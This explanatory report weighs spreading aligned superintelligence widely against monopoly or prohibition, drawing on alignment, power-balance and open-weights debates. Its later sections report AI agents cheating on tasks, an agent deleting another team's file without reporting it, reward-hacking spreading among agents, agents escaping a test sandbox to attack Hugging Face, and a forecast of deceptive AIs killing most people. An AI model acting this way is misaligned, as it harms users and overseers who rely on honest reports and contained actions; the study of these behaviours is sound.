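# Spreading aligned superintelligence widely, as an alternative to monopoly and to a ban

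## What does it mean to spread aligned superintelligence widely?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess programs have long been far better than every human player, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in chemistry, law, programming, persuasion and military planning. Several companies have made building one an explicit goal. Much of the alarm about this is over control, because people may build a superintelligence that does not do what they want.

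A separate worry is that whoever commands a perfectly obedient superintelligence could use it to design weapons, break into networks and run persuasion campaigns at a level no one else can match. Everyone else would then depend on that party's restraint. Some people conclude that nobody should ever build superintelligence, however safely it is engineered. Others reply that the danger comes from only one party having it, and propose spreading it among many people, companies and states so that each can check the others.

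### How obedience turns into power

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) surveys what experts have said about advanced AI and calls the belief behind this worry the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, so progress is no longer limited by the speed of human researchers, and whoever gets there first, even by a small margin, pulls further ahead. The leader then applies the same systems to weapons, cyberattack, missile defence and automated industry. Eventually it can disarm its rivals cheaply and at little risk to itself, and stop anyone else from building a competing system.

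The usual name for that position is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as a level of advantage "sufficient to enable complete world domination", as quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). That paper's stricter definition requires an effective countermeasure against every possible move by one's opponents. An actor stronger than each of its rivals still lacks this advantage if they could defeat it together, just as the strongest child in a playground might win any single fight but lose to the other twenty combined.

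It is uncertain whether superintelligence would give its holder a decisive military advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the possibility seriously, but they also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and other analysts' view that espionage would make any lead short-lived. Amadori and colleagues describe a camp, the "replacement doctrine", whose members expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone military dominance. If that camp is right, superintelligence in the hands of one holder is much less frightening, and spreading it is more a question of economic fairness than of survival.

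Such power might matter even if nobody abused it. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices without having to answer to the other's interests. By this definition, even a kind owner dominates a pet. Sparrow sees the AI itself as the owner, friendly or not, and concludes that we should reconsider whether to research AI at all. The same reasoning applies to a human who holds such power. But Pettit's account also allows a remedy other than giving up the research, because a government does not dominate citizens who can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Spreading superintelligence is meant to keep that last resort available, though it would not satisfy Sparrow if the systems ended up with the power instead of the people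 directing them.

### Aligned with whom?

An intent-aligned system reliably does what its holder wants, whatever that is. A value-aligned system acts on good values of its own and so may refuse, as a pharmacist may refuse to fill a prescription that would poison the patient. The holder is the person, company or state that can direct the system. If a company sets the rules for using its AI and can change them overnight, the company is the holder and the people who use the AI are its customers.

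The fear of domination is mostly about intent alignment, and progress on alignment can make the danger worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) explains that a would-be dictator has little use for an AGI (defined there as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities) that ignores its operators, because a long plan fails if nobody can rely on the machine carrying it out. Alignment makes the system reliable, especially if it keeps following its operators as their wishes change.

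Every aligned system has an alignment target, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe as a group *A* whose goals the system serves. Being aligned to *A* does not commit the system to giving any weight to people outside *A*, so alignment sets no limit on how far it may frustrate their aims. They also note that if *A* contains everyone whose interests count morally, there is nobody outside it to wrong. So alignment does not imply misuse by definition, and whether it allows misuse depends on how wide the target is.

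Broad diffusion gives many independent holders systems of roughly comparable power, but each system still serves its own small *A*, the people it is aligned to. People outside that group rely on their own systems, or their allies', for protection. Aligning a single system to all of humanity would be a different proposal, closer to having one trusted holder, and somebody would have to decide how the system weighs people's conflicting wishes.

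Unless otherwise noted, this report assumes from here on that holders can get AI systems that do what they want. Much of the debate already makes this assumption. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong essay, assumes alignment is solved and argues that AI would still give its controllers immense power, partly because they would need other people less and less. *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties* favors pausing frontier AI development and treats wide access as a contingency plan. It describes terrorism, coups and permanent dictatorship as risks that would remain even after alignment is solved.

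Even if alignment is possible, some holders of superintelligence may not bother with it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that one person who releases a capable agent without safeguards is enough to cause a loss of control. They also describe a slower route, in which companies and armies hand over one decision after another to automated systems because their competitors do, until humans have no meaningful say. This could happen even if every system involved were perfectly obedient.

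### One holder, no holder or many

Any answer to the original worry therefore has to prevent domination by one party, a catastrophic attack by any party, and loss of control to the AI.

In a monopoly, one holder or closely united group has the only superintelligence, or one that no rival can resist. This protects well against attacks by outsiders, who lack the means, and leaves only one project to keep under control. The protection against domination by the holder is the holder's good character and whatever laws the holder continues to obey. Trying to establish a monopoly is also dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a government-led project modelled on the Manhattan Project. They argue that rival states would not wait for it to succeed, and that the site would be easy to spot by satellite and vulnerable to a pre-emptive attack.

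Prohibition is an enforced rule that nobody builds superintelligence. A successful ban would prevent superintelligence from posing any of the three dangers, but also from doing any good. If the ban fails, someone who builds in secret may gain the monopoly it was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium, arguing that militaries want the very capabilities that are hazardous and that, without verification, each side would keep building for fear that the other was doing so in secret. Their criticism applies only in part to a ban backed by inspections and a credible threat of force, though such a ban raises the separate problem of who would enforce it.

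Spreading superintelligence widely is strongest against dictatorship, where monopoly is weakest, because a would-be dictator would face many opponents with similar means. It is at a disadvantage on the other two dangers, attack and loss of control, because each additional holder is another possible attacker and another place where control can fail. Among the strategies that Hendrycks and colleagues examine, the closest is the "hands-off" one: no restrictions on developers, advanced chips on sale to any buyer, and open weights, meaning model files that anyone can download, run and modify. They call it neither credible nor coherent as national security policy. Spreading superintelligence need not go that far, since a government could allow thousands of holders and still forbid particular uses, but such rules would not eliminate the danger of attack.

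### What a balance needs

A unipolar world has one dominant power, and a multipolar world has several that check each other. In a multipolar town with five employers, a worker mistreated by one can go to another, which isn't possible in a unipolar town with only one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, apply these terms to the number of AIs that shape the future. If the AIs are obedient, the number of parties controlling them matters more, since one company might run a million copies and still be one power. "Multipolar" is also vague about how many powers there are. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues use the name Multipolar Strategy for a plan in which rival states deter each other while jointly keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states.

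The hope that several powers will restrain each other comes from relations between states, where it goes by the name of the balance of power. States have no government above them, so each looks to its own strength and guards its position relative to the rest. When one grows too strong, the others have reason to combine, as Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia did against Napoleon's France. Nobody has to be benevolent for this to work. It does need two things to be true:

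1. No party can beat all the others together.
2. No party gains by striking first.

The first condition is in effect that nobody has a decisive strategic advantage. If someone gained one, Rendall and colleagues write, international relations would move from anarchy, in the technical sense of having no ruler over states, to hierarchy. The condition has to hold throughout, including the years when the technology is arriving. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, another LessWrong essay, treats it as implausible that several groups would each hold such an advantage in turn without one of them using it to entrench itself. It is also hard to tell whether the condition holds because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles.

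The rule about striking first is separate, because two evenly matched powers, neither able to win a long war, may each still be tempted to attack first for fear of being attacked. Nuclear strategists widely attribute the relative stability of the later Cold War to each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, as Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

Theorists of the state system could more or less stop there, because small parties could do only limited harm. A minor principality with a grudge was no threat to the continent. Nuclear weapons kept to the pattern: Bostrom counts nine states that possess them and no non-state group believed ever to have done so, and the difficulty of producing fissile material is a large part of the reason. With superintelligence in the hands of thousands or millions of holders, a balance needs something more:

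3. No small holder can ruin everyone.

Counterweights do little against an attacker who needs only one success, such as releasing a single pathogen. A coalition may outmatch that attacker a thousand to one and still lose. The risk also grows with the number of holders of superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder independently has a one-in-a-million chance per year of carrying out an attack that devastates civilisation. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one such attack in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. That is about one in 100,000 for ten holders and about 63 percent for a million.

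The calculation assumes that the chance per holder stays fixed. Advocates of diffusion would dispute this, since the other 999,999 holders can use their systems for defence. How much that helps depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the upper hand in biology, where a pathogen spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure, and in power and water systems, where software may go unpatched for years. They acknowledge that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser is more resilient. Their rule is to spread a dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) widely if it favours defence, and to withhold it if it favours catastrophic offense. This rule is hard to apply to superintelligence, which could produce technologies of both sorts.

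### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom calls the general form of this concern the vulnerable world hypothesis. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, most of them white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely enough that a few actors, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing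 so badly harmed them. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom's leading illustration is a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No single person could wreck civilisation that way, but among billions of people, hundreds would probably each destroy a city, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for extortion. This world fails the requirement that small holders cannot ruin everyone. Bostrom distinguishes it from a "safe first strike" world, where only great powers have the weapons but whoever fires first survives. That world fails a different requirement, that nobody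 gains by striking first, and a world could meet either requirement without meeting the other.

Diffusion is hard to reconcile with all this. It leaves the semi-anarchic condition largely in place, with more actors, the same range of motives and no new authority over them. The general remedies that Bostrom takes most seriously are instead much stronger preventive policing and global governance, which point towards mass surveillance and perhaps a unipolar order. But he also allows that a vulnerability can close, once some technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop the attacks from doing unacceptable damage. The case for many holders depends heavily on that possibility. Their systems would have to produce the protection, and people would have to install it nearly everywhere, before someone in the apocalyptic residual used the same kind of system to attack.

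## Who proposes it, and what exactly would they share?

The idea goes back at least to December 2015, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit company. OpenAI (2015) announced that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Altman's emails to Musk from earlier that year, reproduced in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, show a more competitive motive. Altman thought nobody was likely to stop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested that the mission should be to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment. It is a lot to expect a company to win that race and then give away the technology.

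Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's founders whether a Dr. Evil could use whatever they released. Altman replied that most people are good and together keep villains in check, and that "many, many AIs" would probably do the same. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk also thought many AIs were probably better than a few, though he admitted that the founders had debated Levy's question quite a bit.

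*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the founders' statement as it stood on the day, including the qualification that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". Much of the later argument is about that word, because somebody has to decide how broad a distribution is safe, and whoever decides has power over everyone else's access.

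### An early reply

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the Slate Star Codex essay, thought the founders had ranked the risks in the wrong order. He imagines a group in the 1920s who so fear one country monopolising atomic weapons that they invent a bomb anyone can build from car parts and post the instructions to every household. A bomb built slightly wrong destroys a whole hemisphere, and within a week people have destroyed both hemispheres.

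Alexander then describes a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and build a lead. If Dr. Good publishes everything along the way, the lead disappears, because anyone less careful, such as Dr. Amoral, can download the plans and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing.

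Most of this is about losing control of the AI, and Alexander says he would be delighted to learn that Dr. Evil could control a superintelligence. If alignment takes little effort and everyone bothers with it, Dr. Amoral's haste does much less harm. But the essay also considers an AI that goes from nothing to stronger than the US military very quickly and still obeys its owner. Alexander concedes that Dr. Evil is a real worry in that case, and he takes this as a reason not to share the research. If progress is slower, he expects the government to notice a rising rival and break it up, as it threatened to do with Microsoft. He grants that openness makes the most sense when progress is slow and control is easy, since many people would then have roughly equal AIs. Even if AIs are aligned, he and OpenAI disagree about how fast a leader could pull ahead and whether the government could deal with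 that leader without giving everyone else the same technology.

In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the essay's argument for co-founders Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, and concluded that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI. This is a much weaker promise than publishing the code, because a company can share the benefits of a system that nobody else can run.

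### Personal AGI and personal superintelligence

OpenAI has since become a product company. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman proposed first solving alignment, then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company ...". By alignment he meant getting AI to act on what people collectively want over the long term, which is broader than doing what each holder says. Users would have a lot of freedom within broad bounds set by society, and he asked the world to start discussing those bounds. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he warned more bluntly that centralising the technology in one company or country could lead to ruin.

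The most detailed statement is *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, June 2026), which gives OpenAI three goals. The company wants to build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy while sharing the gains widely, and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" to use however they choose. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, say they want many people, companies and countries to "build, benefit, and hold power". They also want an international organisation that would let the world act together, including by slowing the most advanced development when safety and society's defences need time to catch up.

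Spreading access and slowing development are compatible, since a government might let everyone use this year's models while holding back next year's. But the organisation doing the slowing would need real authority over every leading developer, and people who fear concentrated power will want to know who controls it. The first goal is also in tension with the third. Altman and Pachocki expect AI systems, working with OpenAI's researchers, to do perhaps a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, and they think AI doing AI research will come to determine the pace of progress. If everyone has a personal AGI but only a few companies have automated researchers, those companies will have what matters most for staying ahead. The plan praises "open ecosystems" but contains no commitment to release any model's weights.

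Mark Zuckerberg made a similar offer in July 2025 in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter promising each person a superintelligence to direct towards their own goals. He contrasted this with a view he attributed to others in the industry, in which a centrally directed superintelligence automates all valuable work and humanity lives on a "dole" of its output. He also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Meta had made its name in AI by releasing the weights of its Llama models, and this caution suggested it might stop. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, a proprietary model that Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow.

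In August 2026 Zuckerberg published a far longer case, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which makes the balance of power "the foundation of safety". Free versions would reach billions of people, and people could buy more computing power through a "dynamic auction mechanism". Each agent would share its user's goals and values instead of the company's, apart from "important legal and safety boundaries". In alignment terms, this is an intent-aligned system with some limits the user cannot change. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

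Meta returned to releasing weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small model. In October it released a much larger one, Muse Spark Open (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026), which has 816 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, and runs on a pair of high-end desktop computers. At the end of 2026, Meta sells or gives access to its best model, Muse Wonder, but does not publish its weights. Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

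### Using a system and controlling it

Altman and Zuckerberg both promise that people will be able to use superintelligence. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in his December 2025 essay *Balance of power* that this is not enough, because modern products spread the ability to use a technology without the ability to modify and control it. A farmer could take apart an old tractor, repair it and learn how to build a better one. A tractor that runs on locked software is a better machine, but its owner depends on the manufacturer for repairs. Technology used to spread from leaders to followers partly because people learned how a product worked by owning it, and they learn very little from a service that runs on someone else's computers.

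One of Buterin's remedies is mandated diffusion, in which governments require companies to let their technology and know-how spread. The European Union has imposed a mild version by requiring phones to use a common type of charging port, so that no manufacturer can lock customers into its own. Bans on non-compete clauses have a similar effect, because employees who change jobs take what they have learned with them. A stronger rule for AI might require a developer to publish a model's weights once it is, say, a year old.

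The other remedy is adversarial interoperability, the writer Cory Doctorow's term for making a product that works with an existing one without its maker's permission. Ad blockers and cheap third-party ink cartridges are examples. An AI version might be an agent that moves a user's records and habits from one company's assistant to a rival's. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is similar because the newcomer copies some of the leader's abilities without permission. Meta's letter defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

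Neither remedy is complete. Mandated diffusion requires a government that can compel the leading companies and is willing to give up any special access of its own, and it binds only companies within that government's reach. Adversarial interoperability doesn't depend on such a government, but it works best when the leading company is still selling a product. If the company keeps its strongest system for internal use, outsiders can't connect to it or learn from its outputs.

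### A ladder of sharing

People who agree that superintelligence should be shared may mean very different things. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thinks the short-term effects of openness are mostly good, but finds the longer-term effects much harder to judge. To help compare how the options affect the balance of power, the table below orders them by how much control they transfer, from least to most. "Limits" means whatever the system refuses to do or prevents its user from doing.

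| What people receive | Who can switch it off | Who can remove its limits | Does it check the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits, such as money, medicines and cheap goods | The supplier | The supplier | No |
| Metered access to a system on the supplier's computers | The supplier, one customer at a time if it likes | The supplier | Hardly, unless customers can move to a rival |
| A sealed system that runs on the user's own machine | The user, and the supplier too if the system needs its permission to run | The supplier, unless someone breaks the seal | A little, since the supplier may be unable to take it back |
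| Open weights | Whoever runs each copy; nobody can recall them all | Anyone with the skill and the hardware | Yes, until the supplier has something much stronger |
| The means to train: methods, data, chips and expertise | Each holder, though others can cut off new chips | Each holder | Yes, and it can go on doing so as the technology improves |

Zuckerberg's "dole" and OpenAI's promise to share the economic gains both belong in the top row. Somebody living on those gains might be very comfortable and still have no say in what the superintelligence does. The second row includes OpenAI's personal AGI, as the company has described it so far, and the main part of Meta's plan, the free service with an auction for extra computing power. A billion people with this kind of access would all be customers of one holder.

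Meta also promises a fully private mode, in which even the company could not see what a user's agent knows. That would give people some of the privacy of a sealed system on their own machine, but not the independence, because Meta could still turn off the service or change the agent's limits in an update.

With Muse Spark Open, Meta shares the model's weights, so developers can retrain it for their own purposes. Meta gave it extra safety training before release because it cannot supervise the copies afterwards. The licence restricts some commercial uses, but it would do little to deter someone already planning a crime. Even so, people who download a model do not get everything they would need to make the next one. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* reports that users can download and alter Muse Glimmer, for example, but do not receive everything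 that was used to make it.

Buterin's proposal comes closest to the bottom row, because the ability to modify and control a technology includes the ability to develop it further. OpenAI's 2015 plan also partly fit that row. OpenAI meant to give away its papers, code and patents, but not the computers needed to use them.

Computing power matters at every level, because a holder with more of it can run more copies of the same model and let each one work for longer. In Meta's letter, Zuckerberg argues that the police and the military will stay ahead of criminals because they will have more compute and so "generate significantly more intelligence from the same models". A large company would have the same advantage over its customers, as would a government over its citizens. *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*, an article from PPC Land, notes that he compares one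 person having superintelligence with everyone having it and omits the case in between, where access is broad but unequal. That inequality would show in the auction, and Zuckerberg does not explain how the auction would work. A plan that gives everyone the same model but very different amounts of computing power may therefore fall short of broad diffusion.

### Does metered access leave the power with the seller?

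The simplest criticism of personal AGI as a hosted service is that customers would have better tools but would still depend on the seller. The seller could raise the price, change what the system refuses to do, or cut off a journalist, an opposition party or a whole country. The education researcher Stephen Downes agrees with Zuckerberg that superintelligence should be widely distributed but does not trust him to do this, because Downes sees Meta's history as one of consolidation and control.

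Meta's letter contains several replies. People won't trust an agent with their private affairs if it works against them, so a company that wants billions of users has to serve them. Several leading labs, with models that have different values, could check one another. Zuckerberg also agrees that no one person should decide how superintelligence is deployed, so he has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. OpenAI's answer relies more on outside authority, through public oversight and eventually the proposed international organisation.

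Competition is the best of these replies, as long as it lasts. If one company cuts off a customer, the customer can go to another, which works when there are five comparable suppliers but not when one is far ahead. Competition also relies on sellers to check one another, so the outcome is closer to a small group holding superintelligence than to everyone holding it. The argument from trust works for ordinary use, but a supplier with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer need its customers. Directors may restrain the chief executive, but they sit on the board of the company they are supposed to restrain, and Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled.

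A stronger case for metered access doesn't depend on the seller's motives. A supplier that can cut off a journalist's access can also cut off someone designing a pathogen, and with open weights nobody can do either. Each step from metered access toward open weights therefore makes it harder for the supplier to dominate others, but also harder for anyone to stop an attacker. Someone who fears catastrophic attack more than domination could reasonably prefer to let a few accountable companies keep the power to cut off access.

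### How widely is capability held now?

Present-day AI is already spread in all of these ways except perhaps the last, and open weights have gone further than the leading American companies' policies might suggest. In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, reported that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They also found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes at the price and performance the market wants. Meta had released Muse Spark Open about a month earlier, so the report may understate what American companies will have available in 2027. Europe also has an entrant, the French company Mistral, which has released a model with a trillion parameters,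 according to Kitson.

The report's examples are fairly mundane. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and says they use the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. According to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has a commercial agreement with the developers or has paid them, so spending figures are a poor measure of how far the models have spread.

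These companies are holders in the full sense. They have changed the models to suit themselves, and Alibaba has no contract with Airbnb to cancel and no obvious way to take its models back. The chairmen still worry about dependence, with some reason. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent, and warns that the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. If that warning is right, a company could have a copy that nobody can switch off and still not fully know how it will behave. The chairmen would keep open weights, but they want Americans to build models that companies can download and adapt. This would add suppliers and, on the whole, help diffusion.

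It is harder to tell how far the open models lag behind. The committees' phrase "near-frontier" suggests a modest gap, and Meta claims in its letter that rivals copy innovations "within months", which makes even a two-month lead very valuable. Both descriptions cover models that people outside the leading companies can examine. Meta has published no performance data for Muse Wonder, and outsiders cannot measure the gap to a system that a company has not announced.

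The open models may also depend on the leading companies more than they appear to. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. The chairmen have an interest in saying so, but if they are even partly right, some of today's diffusion depends on the leaders continuing to sell access to their best systems. A company that stopped selling, whether out of caution or ambition, would slow the followers who learn from its models. A lag of a few months, which makes no difference to Airbnb's customer service, could matter a great deal if the leader's systems were improving themselves in the meantime.

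## Why might many holders be safer than one?

If other developers keep up with the leader and superintelligence ends up in many hands, that is not obviously an improvement, because each extra holder is another chance for something to go wrong. Advocates of diffusion reply that something will probably go wrong anyway, and that a world with only one superintelligence would then have nothing to fall back on.

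### A ten percent chance, or a friendly tenth

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate this argument by supposing that each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that it shares those values. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be humanity's advocates. They think people would be safer with a powerful minority on their side than with a single gamble.

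If each system independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one of *n* systems is aligned is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 65 percent for ten systems and over 99 percent for fifty. But a population of fifty would also contain about 45 systems that do not share human values, and the five or so aligned ones might be unable to protect anybody. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein answer that humanity could still have influence as part of a coalition, as small states often do. That requires the other AIs to consider humans and their allies worth having as partners. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also admit that a long war among AIs could kill people as bystanders, and that if such wars are likely enough, gambling on a single system might be safer. The example applies only if the first AI does not destroy its rivals before they can defend themselves, a contest that the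 same paper models.

The AIs in this example act on values of their own. If AIs obey their holders instead, a monopoly makes everything depend on the character of one person or group, and later on that of their successors. Many holders would include both kind and cruel people, so their overall character is more predictable than that of any single holder. The winner of a race for superintelligence is also unlikely to be typical of the public, and may be much more ruthless. Spreading superintelligence still leaves the risk that one small holder could ruin everyone.

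### Do AI systems fail together?

The 10 percent example also assumes that the systems fail largely independently of one another. Suppose every developer uses the same training method, which has a 10 percent chance of working. Then either nearly all the systems are aligned or nearly none are, and having a thousand of them carries the same risk as having one. Dung and Mai (2025) raise a similar problem about using several alignment techniques on one AI in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. The extra techniques help only to the extent that they fail under different conditions.

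Today's language models make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 questions, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Averaging helps much less when errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.77, the average of any number of forecasts is at most about as reliable as the average of 1.3 independent ones, compared with a limit of between three and ten at the human level.

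In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote among them got only 84.3 percent right, worse than the best single model's 90.5 percent. So a group of models can outvote the members that have the right answer. This problem may be worse among more capable models, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors.

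These are mistakes about facts, though, and two models could share a misconception about Colombian law without sharing a tendency to deceive people. Evidence about conduct is more encouraging. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of files, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Faisal gives these rates:

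| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

If all AIs failed together, their cheating rates would be much closer. The population is mixed, as the tolerance argument requires, although the margins of error are wide and cheating on a task is very different from trying to seize power. The table is less reassuring about which AIs would spread, because all four open-weight models, which nobody can recall, cheated more often than the best closed ones. Developers also can't assume that their own models are immune, because Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating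 in every one of its capability evaluations.

Systems that start out different may also become more alike by copying each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. In one experiment, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had passed, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

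The same experiments give some support to the idea of a friendly minority. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's successful cheat. In the large networks, Vaid planted 64 honest agents, a quarter of the population, alongside the cheat. After three more rounds, 30 percent of the other agents were cheating when the honest agents kept quiet, and 12 percent were when they posted warnings. An honest minority of that size could therefore slow the spread of bad conduct but not stop it. This is much less certain to hold for superintelligent systems that have something to gain from ignoring the warnings.

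### Room for a second attempt

Having many AIs also gives people more than one try at alignment. If a single superintelligence takes control of everything, its designers have only one chance to get its values right, and engineers rarely get a complicated machine right the first time. In 2015 nobody knew how to align a system like GPT-4, partly because nobody had seen one. Developers worked out reasonably good methods by watching earlier language models fail. If several AIs of similar strength coexist, a flawed one may do damage, but the others can contain it while its makers correct the next version.

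Something like this already happens. In Faisal's figures, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI's premises reconstructing what the agents had done and why, and the evaluation organisation METR published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face survived, and other developers can now test for the same behaviour.

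People can learn this way only from failures they notice and survive. A superintelligence that hides its goals or helps somebody release a pathogen might not leave anyone the chance to improve the next model. Having many holders can also make the lessons harder to apply. If a model with open weights turns out to be dangerous, its developer can fix the next release, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using it. A monopolist could replace every copy, and could also spend years testing prototypes without worrying that a rival would overtake it.

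But a monopolist might not use that freedom well. It has strong reasons to hide an embarrassing failure, and no competitor has the expertise to expose it. Testing also cannot reproduce everything that happens when a system gains real power, and a sole superintelligence would gain it only once. The argument from repeated attempts is therefore quite good while systems are weak enough for others to contain, but it gets weaker as a single failure becomes more damaging. It supports spreading AI gradually more than it supports giving everyone a new superintelligence on the day it is ready.

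### What if the victims have superintelligence too?

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. In its darker ending, an American company called OpenBrain trusts AIs that secretly have other goals, and in 2030 an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely improves. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the plains with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit the world's buildings with sensors and air filters.

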